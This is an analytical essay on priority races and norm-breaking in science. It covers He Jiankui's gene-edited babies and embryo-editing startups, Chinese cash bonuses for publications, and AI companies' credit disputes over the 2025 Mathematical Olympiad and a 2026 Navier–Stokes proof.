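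More recent evidence is less useful. In 2025 an account in his name on X posted "The world owes me a Nobel prize", one of several posts collected in *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. But *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that his partner at the time, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, ran the account for a while, so she may have written some of the posts. Both articles are from Biopolitical Times, which belongs to an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing.

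He Jiankui wanted to be first, but it is unclear whether he was in a priority race, because no other team is known to have been close to starting a pregnancy with edited embryos in 2018. He may still have feared that one was, just as structural biologists overestimate the chance that somebody will scoop them. His case most resembles that of Cline, who broke the rules to do something new although no identifiable rival was about to do it.

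### How he read the experts' reports

Baltimore, who chaired the 2015 summit, said that scientists should not use edited embryos to establish a pregnancy, and his committee called clinical use irresponsible until it was shown to be safe (PBS, *Gene editing designer babies would be ‘irresponsible,’ says international scientific committee*, 2015). In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies differed slightly, finding that heritable editing was not yet acceptable but might one day be justified for certain medical purposes. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* notes that this finding surprised some people and implied that clinical trials could begin once scientists understood the risks better.

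He Jiankui read the 2017 report very selectively, treating it as a step towards permission and citing it in support of his trial. The committee wanted heritable editing limited to serious diseases that parents had no other reasonable way to avoid, with strict oversight and good evidence of safety first. His experiment failed these tests because sperm washing was a reasonable alternative and he had no independent oversight.

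But the committee had not asked for a ban or a moratorium. Dickenson (2020) complained that experts had abandoned the old consensus against heritable editing and begun planning a route towards it. A list of conditions can be more useful than a flat prohibition, because scientists can see what they would need to show. But unless some authority has to agree, an ambitious scientist can decide for himself that he has met the conditions.

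### Who knew beforehand

Several American scientists knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. In January 2019 the Associated Press published emails in which he told Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised his company, about the pregnancy. Mello replied in April 2018 that he disapproved and would rather not hear more about it, but Mello remained an adviser until after the news broke. He Jiankui had also worked in Stephen Quake's laboratory at Stanford, and the New York Times reported that he told Quake about the pregnancy too.

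Two other Stanford professors had discussed his plans with him. Matthew Porteus, who develops gene-editing treatments, said he had called the idea reckless. William Hurlbut, a bioethicist, had argued with him for hours about the ethics and came to suspect that he was going ahead. Stanford investigated all three men and cleared them in April 2019. It found that they had not taken part in the research and had raised concerns with him.

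None of them warned the public or, as far as is known, the Chinese authorities. Some had spoken to him in confidence, Quake said he had assumed the work had proper approval, and a professor in California had no obvious authority to contact about a hospital in Shenzhen. They also lost nothing by staying silent, while a false accusation could have embarrassed them. But a norm is hard to enforce when people who suspect a breach do not report it. As with the gene-splicing cases of 1977 and 1980, the public found out from a journalist.

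### Punishment and refusal to publish

He had written a paper on the twins and, according to MIT Technology Review, offered it to *Nature* and then to *JAMA*, an American medical journal. Neither published it. *The CRISPR Journal* had just printed an article in which he and his colleagues proposed ethical principles for embryo editing. The journal retracted the article in February 2019 because they had not disclosed their own clinical work.

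He was still recognized as the first despite the journals' refusals, because he had announced the births in online videos and spoken about them at the second international summit, held in Hong Kong that week. Journals can't withhold credit for a birth as easily as they can for a laboratory result. Without a paper, however, other scientists had no published account of the experiment to build on and cite. Outsiders had to judge it from slides and leaked excerpts, even though the children's safety was medically important.

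The Chinese government could punish him more severely. His university dismissed him in January 2019. In December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues.

He probably did not expect such a severe punishment. Chinese guidelines had prohibited gene editing for reproduction since 2003, but they carried no clear penalty. In March 2015 the bioethicist Tetsuya Ishii had warned that China did not strictly enforce similar rules, pointing to its failure to eliminate unauthorised stem-cell clinics. If he did not foresee the punishment, it could not have deterred him. It may well have deterred others, especially after China made it a specific crime in 2021 to implant an edited embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

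### Lone rule-breaker or product of his field

Many scientists and officials described him as a rogue. *Gene-edited babies*, an opinion piece from the days after the announcement, blamed "the reckless actions of one scientist". Chinese investigators reached a similar conclusion in January 2019. They said he had raised his own money, avoided supervision and used a forged ethics approval. He had also arranged for other men to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment.

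Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, thinks this account places too little blame on other scientists. He interviewed He Jiankui at length and described the conversations in a 2021 essay for MIT Technology Review. He Jiankui told Hurlbut that at a small meeting on gene editing in Berkeley in January 2017, a senior American scientist remarked that great breakthroughs had often come from one or two people acting boldly. The remark influenced He, who came to believe that society would never agree in advance, but that people would accept edited babies once somebody had produced a healthy one.

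In Hurlbut's view, the field had taught He Jiankui that heritable editing was coming, that scientists should decide when, and that the pioneer would be forgiven. Hurlbut had criticised scientists' control of the subject well before the scandal. *Calling for “More than a Moratorium” on Human Germline Modification* recounts that he and two colleagues argued in 2015 that heritable editing required more than a moratorium.

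Both accounts warrant caution. Chinese officials had an interest in presenting the affair as one man's crime, since local authorities had encouraged and supported ambitious scientists like him. Hurlbut relied heavily on what He Jiankui told him after his disgrace, when it suited the scientist to spread the blame. Hurlbut is also the son of William Hurlbut, one of the professors He had confided in.

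Baltimore, who did not defend He, called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community", as quoted in *Heritable consequences*, an essay published by the science writers' association NASW. At the 2015 summit, Baltimore himself had explicitly drawn the ethical line that He was accused of crossing, so the essay goes too far when it adds that nobody had ever done so. The line was clear enough, but no one had the job of enforcing it between countries.

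The two accounts also explain different parts of his behaviour. He forged an approval and swapped blood samples, so he knew that he was breaking rules, and no remark at a meeting in Berkeley made him do that. But he also prepared videos, hired a publicist and agreed to speak at a summit, which he would not have done if he had expected prison. He evidently thought that his colleagues would come to accept what he had done. He plausibly got that belief from the culture that Hurlbut describes, and the polite silence of people he had told can only have strengthened it. Thousands of scientists worked in the same culture without doing anything similar, so the culture is at most a partial cause.

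### Companies enter the field

The scandal did not deter everyone. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he planned to implant embryos with an edited CCR5 gene and would seek approval. He later recruited deaf couples for a similar project, but no edited babies are known to have resulted. In 2025 three American companies said they were interested in editing embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, which Cathy Tie co-founded. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had edited embryos in Mitalipov's laboratory, told Undark that during his six years in the field there had been no sign that people wanted to take embryo editing to the clinic, but suddenly there was more than one company.

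They had rich supporters. Preventive raised $30 million, and its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026). Before investing, Armstrong had written that the time was right to build "the defining company" in the field. That sounds like a race, though a company that comes first gains customers and patents more than scientific credit.

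Few patients need embryo editing, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help mainly couples whose embryos would all be affected. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, across 19 single-gene disorders. A 2020 report by American and British academies estimated that India has up to 200 such couples for beta-thalassaemia, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands for sickle cell disease. A company in California that needs to repay its investors would probably need a larger market. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry, a co-founder of another company, showed a slide with the claim that germline modification is only for enhancement.

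The companies have mostly promised to be careful. "We want to be the company that does this in the light," Tie told NPR (2025). But they have also looked for ways around the law. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, where Congress has since 2015 barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Bootstrap Bio might begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. Cline had also gone abroad when his university was slow to approve his experiment.

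Patents are another obstacle. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses newer forms of CRISPR that change DNA without cutting both strands, and it told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. Like the funding conditions imposed on flu researchers, a licence condition binds every licensed company at once. It would not stop a company that found an unpatented method or worked where the patent did not apply.

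So far the companies have failed for ordinary reasons. Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics stopped work around the same time after its founders fell out. In March 2026 Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. She has suggested that state "right to try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, might offer a way around the federal restrictions. With only a few small companies left, a close race is hard to find, though a company could hide its progress as structural biologists do.

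### The call for a ten-year moratorium

In 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Lanphier chaired the Alliance when he made his appeal a decade earlier. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also argue for waiting at least ten years, on the grounds that there is little medical need, nobody has shown that the method is safe, and the ethical and governance questions remain open.

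These organisations represent thousands of scientists and many of the main gene-therapy companies, so their agreement matters. But it is easy for them to agree, because their members treat patients with edits that nobody inherits. They would lose almost nothing from a pause on embryo editing and might lose a great deal if a damaged baby turned the public against all gene editing. The companies that would have to give something up have not joined. A ten-year pause also leaves open what should happen if the technical problems are solved sooner or remain unsolved when it ends.

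The science has improved since Huang's experiment. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University posted a preprint on base editing, which swaps single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The technique changed the intended letters in human embryos with relatively high efficiency and without the abnormal chromosome numbers that ordinary CRISPR had caused. The team still called clinical use premature. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) praised the work and argued that such rapid progress required a temporary moratorium on heritable editing.

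Voluntary restraint becomes harder to maintain as embryo editing becomes more reliable, because whoever waits gives up more. When CRISPR worked in 4 of 54 embryos, a company gave up very little by waiting because it had nothing to sell. At the end of September 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells in New York and hoped to show that the benefits outweighed the risks.

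## Cash bonuses for papers in China

When Junjiu Huang's group submitted its paper on edited embryos in 2015, many Chinese universities were paying their scientists tens of thousands of dollars for an article in *Nature* or *Science*. These bonuses added to the reward for being first, so they might have tempted some scientists to take ethical risks. They are also relevant to the older question of whether scientists race for money or prestige. In 2020 the Chinese government tried to abolish the bonuses, but a paper in a famous journal remained as prestigious as before.

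### What universities paid

Around 1990, the physics department of Nanjing University began paying its scientists $25 for each paper in Web of Science, a database of mostly international journals. Nanjing ranked first in China for such papers seven years in a row during the 1990s, and other universities copied its methods. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) covers 168 bonus policies that 100 universities issued between 1999 and 2016. The policies offered between $30 and $165,000 for a paper in natural science, engineering or medicine.

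Some universities paid the same bonus for every paper, but most based the amount on the journal. Many used the journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its recent papers, or a ranking based on it. Papers in *Nature* and *Science* usually had a separate rate. Among 40 universities whose policies went back to 2008, the average bonus for a paper in either journal rose from $26,212 that year to $43,783 in 2016. By then a paper in *PNAS*, another prestigious journal, earned only $3,513. Under 118 of the 168 policies, only the first author could claim the money.

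The Chinese government gave most of its support to 39 leading universities and some extra funding to another 73. The remaining 1,124 had far smaller budgets, yet those in the sample offered the largest bonuses.

| Average bonus in 2016 | Leading universities | Second tier | Other universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | $38,846 | $53,823 | $63,187 |
| *PNAS* | $2,704 | $4,113 | $5,488 |
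| *PLOS ONE* | $401 | $783 | $1,661 |

Quan and colleagues think that the ordinary universities paid more because they needed papers more. A large offer may also have cost them little, since their scientists rarely got into *Nature*. The leading universities paid less for papers in every journal but favoured the top journals more strongly. They offered about 97 times as much for a paper in *Nature* as for one in *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that accepts sound papers whether or not they are important, while the ordinary universities offered 38 times as much.

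Quan and colleagues use an average professor's salary of about $8,600 a year, which makes the average *Nature* bonus worth five years' pay and the largest nearly twenty. The comparison is rough. The salary comes from a 2012 book, and pay may have risen by 2016, which would make these multiples too high. But the salary is adjusted for China's lower prices and the bonuses are not, which makes the multiples too low.

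Few scientists received such sums. In a survey of 731 researchers in China, 75 per cent said their department or university paid bonuses for papers in foreign journals, but the usual amount was 500 to 5,000 yuan, or roughly $75 to $750 (*China's science, technology, engineering, and mathematics (STEM) research environment*). Researchers who won large awards could not always keep all the money. Sichuan Agricultural University gave a team 13.5 million yuan, about $2 million, for a paper in *Cell* in 2017. Enago's *Paid to Publish* reports that only 0.5 million yuan of it was for personal use, to be shared among 27 researchers.

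### Why the journal's name favours firsts

A bonus that depends on which journal publishes a paper indirectly rewards being first, because editors at leading journals want new and striking results. Hill and Stein found that scooped teams in structural biology were less likely to publish in these journals. A scooped Chinese team could therefore lose a bonus as well as citations.

If the winner of a race publishes in *Nature* and the loser in *PNAS*, the priority premium in cash alone is about $40,000 at the average bonuses for 2016. In the two-lab example, a lab gains by breaking a norm when the expected sanction is below half the premium, or $20,000, which is more than two years' salary. In most races less money is at stake. If coming second only lowered a team's chance of publishing in *Nature* from 50 to 40 per cent, and *PNAS* would take the paper otherwise, the premium would be about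 $4,000 and the threshold $2,000.

Bonuses for ordinary papers, by contrast, encourage safe, routine experiments. A professor named Gao at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal, nearly all of them reports of new crystal structures from his laboratory. Between 2004 and 2009 he collected more than half of all the bonuses his university paid. A scientist can earn money this way without beating a rival or defying an ethics committee.

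### Submissions, acceptances and duplicated images

The best evidence on what bonuses achieve comes from *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011), which used records shared by *Science* of its submissions from 2000 to 2009 to compare 30 countries. Eleven of them had introduced a new reward for publishing during the decade. The study controlled for each country's research spending and for the general growth in submissions. Cash bonuses in China, South Korea and Turkey were associated with about 46 per cent more submissions but no detectable change in the number of papers that *Science* published.

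However, the estimate for published papers is compatible with anything from a fall of almost half to a rise of about three-quarters, so the bonuses may have had an effect that the study could not detect. The acceptance rate fell in the countries that paid bonuses, but this result weakened when the economists accounted for international collaboration and the nationalities of the journal's editors.

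Franzoni and colleagues say that they cannot test for causality. They also date the Chinese bonuses from 2001, when the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences began to pay them, although Nanjing had started a decade earlier. The bonuses probably persuaded more scientists to submit papers to *Science*, but submission records do not show whether anyone worked faster or took more risks in the laboratory.

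There is some evidence that bonuses encourage dishonesty. In *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country*, Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues (2022) compared each of 293 *PLOS ONE* papers containing duplicated images with two unproblematic papers from the same country. They concentrated on the kinds of duplication most likely to be deliberate. In China and South Korea, the only countries in the sample they classed as paying bonuses, the risk of such duplication was higher for productive scientists early in their careers and for those at lower-ranking institutions. They found no such pattern in the other countries.

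One would expect this if bonuses were to blame, because young scientists have less reputation to lose and poorer universities paid more. But 136 of the problematic papers came from China and only 10 from South Korea, so almost anything distinctive about Chinese science could have produced the same result. The figures for Chinese universities are also weak evidence against the bonus explanation. Ordinary universities paid four times as much for a *PLOS ONE* paper as leading universities did, yet their scientists were only slightly more likely to have duplicated images, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

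### Money and prestige as motives

Academics often deny that the money motivates them. Xin Xu, an education researcher at Oxford, interviewed 65 humanities and social science academics at six Chinese universities. Times Higher Education's *Chinese scholars ‘show mixed responses’ to ‘cash for articles’* (2019) reports that half supported the bonuses, while the bonuses made 14 less willing to publish abroad. Sixteen made no attempt to publish internationally. Some said the bonuses did not reflect their motive, which was "the pursuit of knowledge".

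Such denials are weak evidence. Merton pointed out that science has a norm that researchers should be disinterested, so academics have reason to play down the money in interviews. Bonuses also tend to be lower in the humanities, and a biologist with a chance of $40,000 might answer differently. But the academics who gave up on international journals also gave up the bonuses, which makes their denials easier to believe.

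Franzoni and colleagues provide the best comparison between cash and career incentives. Germany and Spain linked publications to salary or promotion instead of paying a bonus for each paper. Submissions to *Science* from these countries rose by only about 12 per cent, but the number of published papers rose by about 34 per cent. Perhaps scientists who want a promotion work on better papers, while those who want a bonus submit whatever is ready. However, these were only two countries, and their scientists may already have been better placed to write the kind of paper that *Science* accepts.

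Scientists rarely choose between money and prestige, because the same paper brings both. Even a scientist who cared only about income might pursue a famous first, because it could lead to a promotion that raises their salary for years, while a bonus is paid only once.

Several other countries have also rewarded researchers for publishing, and China was unusual mainly in the size of its largest bonuses. South Korea's science ministry offered about $3,000 for a paper in journals such as *Nature*, and Turkey's research council offered about $800 for a science paper in a top-ranked journal. In Australia, the University of New South Wales Canberra offered up to A$10,000 in extra research funding for a paper in *Nature* or *Science*, according to Research Professional News. Retraction Watch's *Paid to publish* (2017) reported that some scientists outside China could earn almost $14,000 a paper.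 Colombia has tied academics' salaries to their publications since 2002 (*A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*).

### The ban of 2020

In February 2020 China's science and education ministries told universities to stop paying for papers and not to hire or promote researchers solely on their number of papers or citations. Research-intensive universities had until 31 July to revise their rules, and any institution that carried on could lose its funding for special projects (*Nature Index's China bans cash rewards for publishing papers*, 2020). China Daily's *China moves to change paper reliant academic evaluation system in universities* quotes the ministries' assurance that they did not want scientists to stop publishing in international journals.

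Some universities still openly pay for papers. *1m yuan rewards for papers in top journal spark debate* (Zou, 2024) reports that two universities of Chinese medicine, in Nanjing and Guizhou, each gave a team 1 million yuan (about $138,000) for a paper in *Nature*. The Nanjing paper was the university's first in the journal in 70 years, and the Guizhou paper was the first from anywhere in the province. Peng Li, who led the Guizhou team, has since become a full professor and deputy director of a hospital laboratory.

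Bonuses also extend to less famous journals. In January 2024, almost four years after the ban, a vocational college in the city of Nanchong issued new rules on research rewards. A former teacher there says the college owes him 35,000 yuan, nearly $5,000, for a paper in *Scientific Reports*. The college refuses to pay because he has left, not because such bonuses are forbidden. In *高校以教职工离职为由拒付科研奖励*, a commentary from the Chinese news site The Paper, Zhong Yuhao (2026) sides with the teacher. Zhong praises Tibet University, which in 2025 asked its departments to make sure that former staff also applied for rewards, though those rewards may have covered more than papers.

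Nobody seems to have repeated Quan and colleagues' survey since the ban, so it is unclear how many universities have stopped paying bonuses. Three or four examples of continued payment among more than a thousand universities are consistent with widespread compliance, but they suggest that a university can pay without much fear of punishment.

Universities face a problem similar to that of the two labs, which gives them a reason to defy the ban. Chu Zhaohui, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Educational Sciences, told Zou that papers in top journals help a university attract students and government funds. All universities would save money if they stopped paying bonuses together, but one that stops alone may fall behind those that still pay. Even before the ban, some kept their bonuses confidential so that competitors would not match them.

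China's total output of papers has not fallen since the reforms, although Futao Huang, who studies higher education at Hiroshima University, thought it might. He also expected the reforms to reduce the number of poor or fraudulent papers. Chinese scientists published about 604,000 papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025, according to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), and citations to papers without foreign co-authors rose from below the world average to about level with it. China's output in the Nature Index, which counts papers in a selected group of leading journals, rose by 22.4 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research* (2026).

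Chinese scientists evidently did not need a nationwide system of bonuses to keep publishing in good journals. But this is weak evidence about whether money or prestige motivates them more, because some universities continued to pay bonuses and Chinese research was growing for other reasons.

It is harder to tell whether the ban reduced misconduct. *Mapping retracted articles and exploring regional differences in China, 2012–2023* reports that journals retracted between 253 and 325 papers by Chinese authors each year from 2012 to 2018, then 5,668 in 2023. This rise is weak evidence that the ban failed, because a journal may retract a paper years after publishing it, and one publisher's mass retractions can dominate the figures. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* notes that about 8,200 of the 9,600 papers that the publisher Hindawi retracted had a Chinese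 co-author.

Scientists who admit to misconduct tend to blame their employers' demands. Zhang Xinqu and Wang Peng, sociologists at the University of Hong Kong, interviewed staff at three leading Chinese universities. One interviewee admitted to misconduct under pressure to keep a job (University of Marburg's *Elite researchers in China say they had ‘no choice’* (2024)). One head of faculty reportedly told academics to leave as soon as possible if they missed their publication targets. Semafor's *Chinese scientists admit to faking research over institutional pressure* reports that other Chinese scientists found the study too negative and its sample too small. If the interviewees are right, abolishing bonuses would not remove the stronger pressure, which is the fear of losing their jobs.

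### Bonuses and ethical risks

No study seems to have linked cash bonuses to breaches of research restraint. The work on duplicated images concerns fraud, which is different from doing an experiment that colleagues have agreed to avoid. In some cases a bonus may discourage a breach, because the university pays only if a journal accepts the paper. He Jiankui, for example, could not have earned a bonus for his work on edited babies unless a journal was willing to publish it.

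*Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* (Liao, Ma and Lei, 2023) examines why China has had several biomedical research scandals. It blames some researchers' weak grasp of ethics and an ambition to be "the first in the world", which draws on a national belief that science is the route to strength. Promotion and funding depend heavily on papers, and the state offers top scientists high salaries and new laboratories. The rules had gaps and carried few penalties, and some ethics committees lacked expertise or independence. The paper's analysis of the causes does not single out cash bonuses.

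Several of their cases point to looser rules. In 2008 a scientist from Tufts University fed genetically modified rice to schoolchildren in Hunan without their parents' informed consent. Her Chinese collaborators might have hoped for bonuses, but she worked for an American university. The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero knew that no country in Europe or North America would approve his plan for a human head transplant, and he took it to China after his university in Turin dismissed him. China's health authorities eventually stopped the trial.

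Liao and colleagues also compare He Jiankui with other scientists who pursued sensational results, including Hwang Woo Suk in South Korea and Paolo Macchiarini in Sweden. Hwang published his fraudulent papers on cloned human embryos before the South Korean government introduced its bonus in 2006, and European universities have traditionally not paid for papers. So scientists will take such risks for fame and funding even without a government bonus. A bonus could still add to the temptation, but there is a stronger case for blaming grants, careers and weak oversight.

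A better test would compare ethical breaches at universities that paid large bonuses with those at universities that paid small ones, or compare breaches before and after the 2020 ban on bonuses. Both comparisons would be difficult because known breaches are rare and many probably stay hidden. A fall in breaches after the ban would also be hard to attribute to it, because in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

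## AI companies and the race for mathematical firsts

AI companies pursue famous mathematical results even without a cash bonus, because solving a hard problem is good advertising for a model. Everyone can see that earlier models, and often people, had failed to solve it, and mathematicians or a computer can check the answer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have competed for such firsts since 2025, and critics have twice accused OpenAI of taking attention or credit that belonged to others. These disputes mostly concern norms of credit and courtesy, and nobody was in physical danger, so they are better evidence of how much companies want to be first than of the harm a race can do.

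### The Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six very hard problems for school students from over 100 countries. In 2025, several AI companies tried their models on the same problems. OpenAI announced on 19 July that its model had solved five of them, enough for a gold medal, and Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers (Luong and Lockhart, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its model's answers (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*).

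The companies disagree about what the organisers asked of them. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that Harmonic, another AI company that took part, said the Olympiad's board had asked participating companies to hold their results until 28 July. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said, without mentioning a date, that the board had asked all AI labs to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody had requested a longer delay. Willison quotes both men in a blog post that has the same title as Google's announcement.

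The timing is also disputed. A commenter in the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* passed on a friend's claim that OpenAI had made its announcement before the closing ceremony. Brown said the announcement came after the ceremony, at about 6 p.m. local time. *IMO 2025* (2025), a first-hand account, says an AI company made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals, which fits Brown's version better. It also says the students deserved public attention for much longer.

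These accounts may all be roughly true. The board could have given participants a date while one of its members told OpenAI only about the ceremony. OpenAI had declined an invitation to a version of the contest that used Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so it was not a participant. Brown says the company did not know about the informal test that Google took. If so, OpenAI broke no promise, although it could have asked more than one organiser what they wanted.

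The board asked only for an embargo, so the companies would have given up little by complying. Participants had a reason to comply because they wanted official grades and the organisers' goodwill, but OpenAI had no official grade to lose. After OpenAI's announcement, Google moved its own forward by a week, which Hassabis said it had permission to do. Harmonic still planned to wait until 28 July. Competition clearly changed Google's date, but it may not explain OpenAI's, because OpenAI may have thought it was free to announce.

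### The Navier–Stokes dispute by date

The dispute of September 2026 concerned a much greater prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow blow-up, in which a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

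A solver could win by proving any of four statements, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that blow-up can happen, with a smooth outside force allowed to push the fluid. The related Euler equations leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to even out a flow. Mathematicians saw blow-up in those equations as a step towards Navier–Stokes.

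Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked privately for about a year on blow-up with an outside force. They built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and used several AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Most of the dates below come from The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

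| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blow-up for the Euler equations with a force | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | Lean confirms their proof | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that somebody has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
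| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician, who asks for details and offers computing power | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's system finds a proof of blow-up for Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI |
| 6 September | Buckmaster talks to OpenAI researchers | Both |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their Euler work, and Buckmaster makes his complaints public | Public record |
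| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof | Public record |

OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after the pair's, according to Quanta Magazine. About 10,000 AI agents, copies of the model working together, had found the company's proof in 88 hours. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The proof assistant Lean confirmed the result, which establishes statements C and D.

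The dispute is over how OpenAI came to overtake Buckmaster and Alpöge and how it behaved when it contacted them, not over who proved what first. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to prove blow-up for the Euler equations with a force, and they had not solved Navier–Stokes.

### The calls of 6 September

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, first approached Alpöge by text message, and has confirmed that a screenshot of the message is genuine. In it he offered to recognise the pair's priority and wrote that "all the academic accolades for this historic result" would go to them. At the time, OpenAI believed that they had also solved Navier–Stokes. The message supports Bubeck's claim that he began with good intentions, but it doesn't establish what he said later.

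In conversations with Buckmaster, Bubeck learned that the pair had solved only the Euler problem. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

Bubeck denies ever asking to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He says the two sides were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he remarked that it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He thought it would be wrong for a rival's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologised for the career remark, which he says he retracted immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that everyone on his team had acted with integrity.

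The two accounts overlap more than the public quarrel suggests. Both men describe a proposal for Buckmaster to write up OpenAI's proof, and both say that Alpöge's employer was an obstacle to including him. They disagree about what Bubeck meant and how he said it. Buckmaster declined the offers. No independent inquiry has tested either account.

They also disagree about how much people contributed to the proof. In his message, Bubeck mentioned "very little human input", which Buckmaster says was untrue. OpenAI says its staff divided the agents into groups, moved them to the most promising problem and passed useful ideas between them. Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to help with the mathematics. The staff may therefore have managed the search closely without supplying its main ideas.

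### What the rumour changed

Altman wrote that online rumours of a success by Anthropic prompted OpenAI's effort, and that his team was "curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI also wanted to test a model that had suddenly improved, so it would probably have tried these problems before long. The rumours determined when it started and perhaps how much it spent.

The rumour was also wrong, because nobody had yet solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI spent millions of dollars trying to match the rumoured proof and found a valid proof in the process.

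Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to outside forces, a neglected part of the problem, only after hearing rumours of the pair's work, according to Scientific American. OpenAI replies that it gave different groups of agents all four versions of the problem. Its system also solved the Euler problem without an outside force, which is a different theorem from the pair's. That makes copying less likely, but the proof wouldn't show whether OpenAI had picked up a hint about where to look.

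An influence through Codex is even harder to rule out, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into it throughout the project. OpenAI said on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the drafts. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI later investigated the pair's previous two months of Codex prompts and concluded that the prompts could not have influenced the system. Those months include the breakthrough of 15 August but not most of the year's work. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

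The race made the pair's own papers worse. Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks making the machine-written proofs readable. He apologised for the quality of what they published instead, and said that outside pressure had hurried them. Structural biologists hurry in the same way, but this team had already held back a finished result to explain it properly.

No rule reserves a Millennium problem for whoever is closest to solving it. OpenAI would clearly have broken a norm if it had used private drafts, but nobody has shown that it did. OpenAI admits that the race caused its sudden effort, but the race may not have led it to break any norm.

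OpenAI was willing to give the pair the academic credit and said it did not intend to claim the prize, so it evidently cared most about showing what its model could do. Splitting the credit works in the two-lab example, but it would work much less well for companies competing to have the most impressive model, because a company can give away the academic credit and still get most of what it wants.

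### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, announced it and invited others to add their names. More than 7,000 people signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

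The medallists argued that mathematics exists to increase people's "conceptual understanding and insight" as well as to solve problems. They warned that the "mass production" of AI proofs endangered this understanding, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. They also complained that races between companies reward quick announcements over readable arguments, attribution and careful review.

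Mathematicians had set out more definite norms in June, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. It called for disclosure, proper attribution, human responsibility, open science and independent review. OpenAI's effort three months later suggests that such a declaration does little to restrain a company that thinks its rival is ahead.

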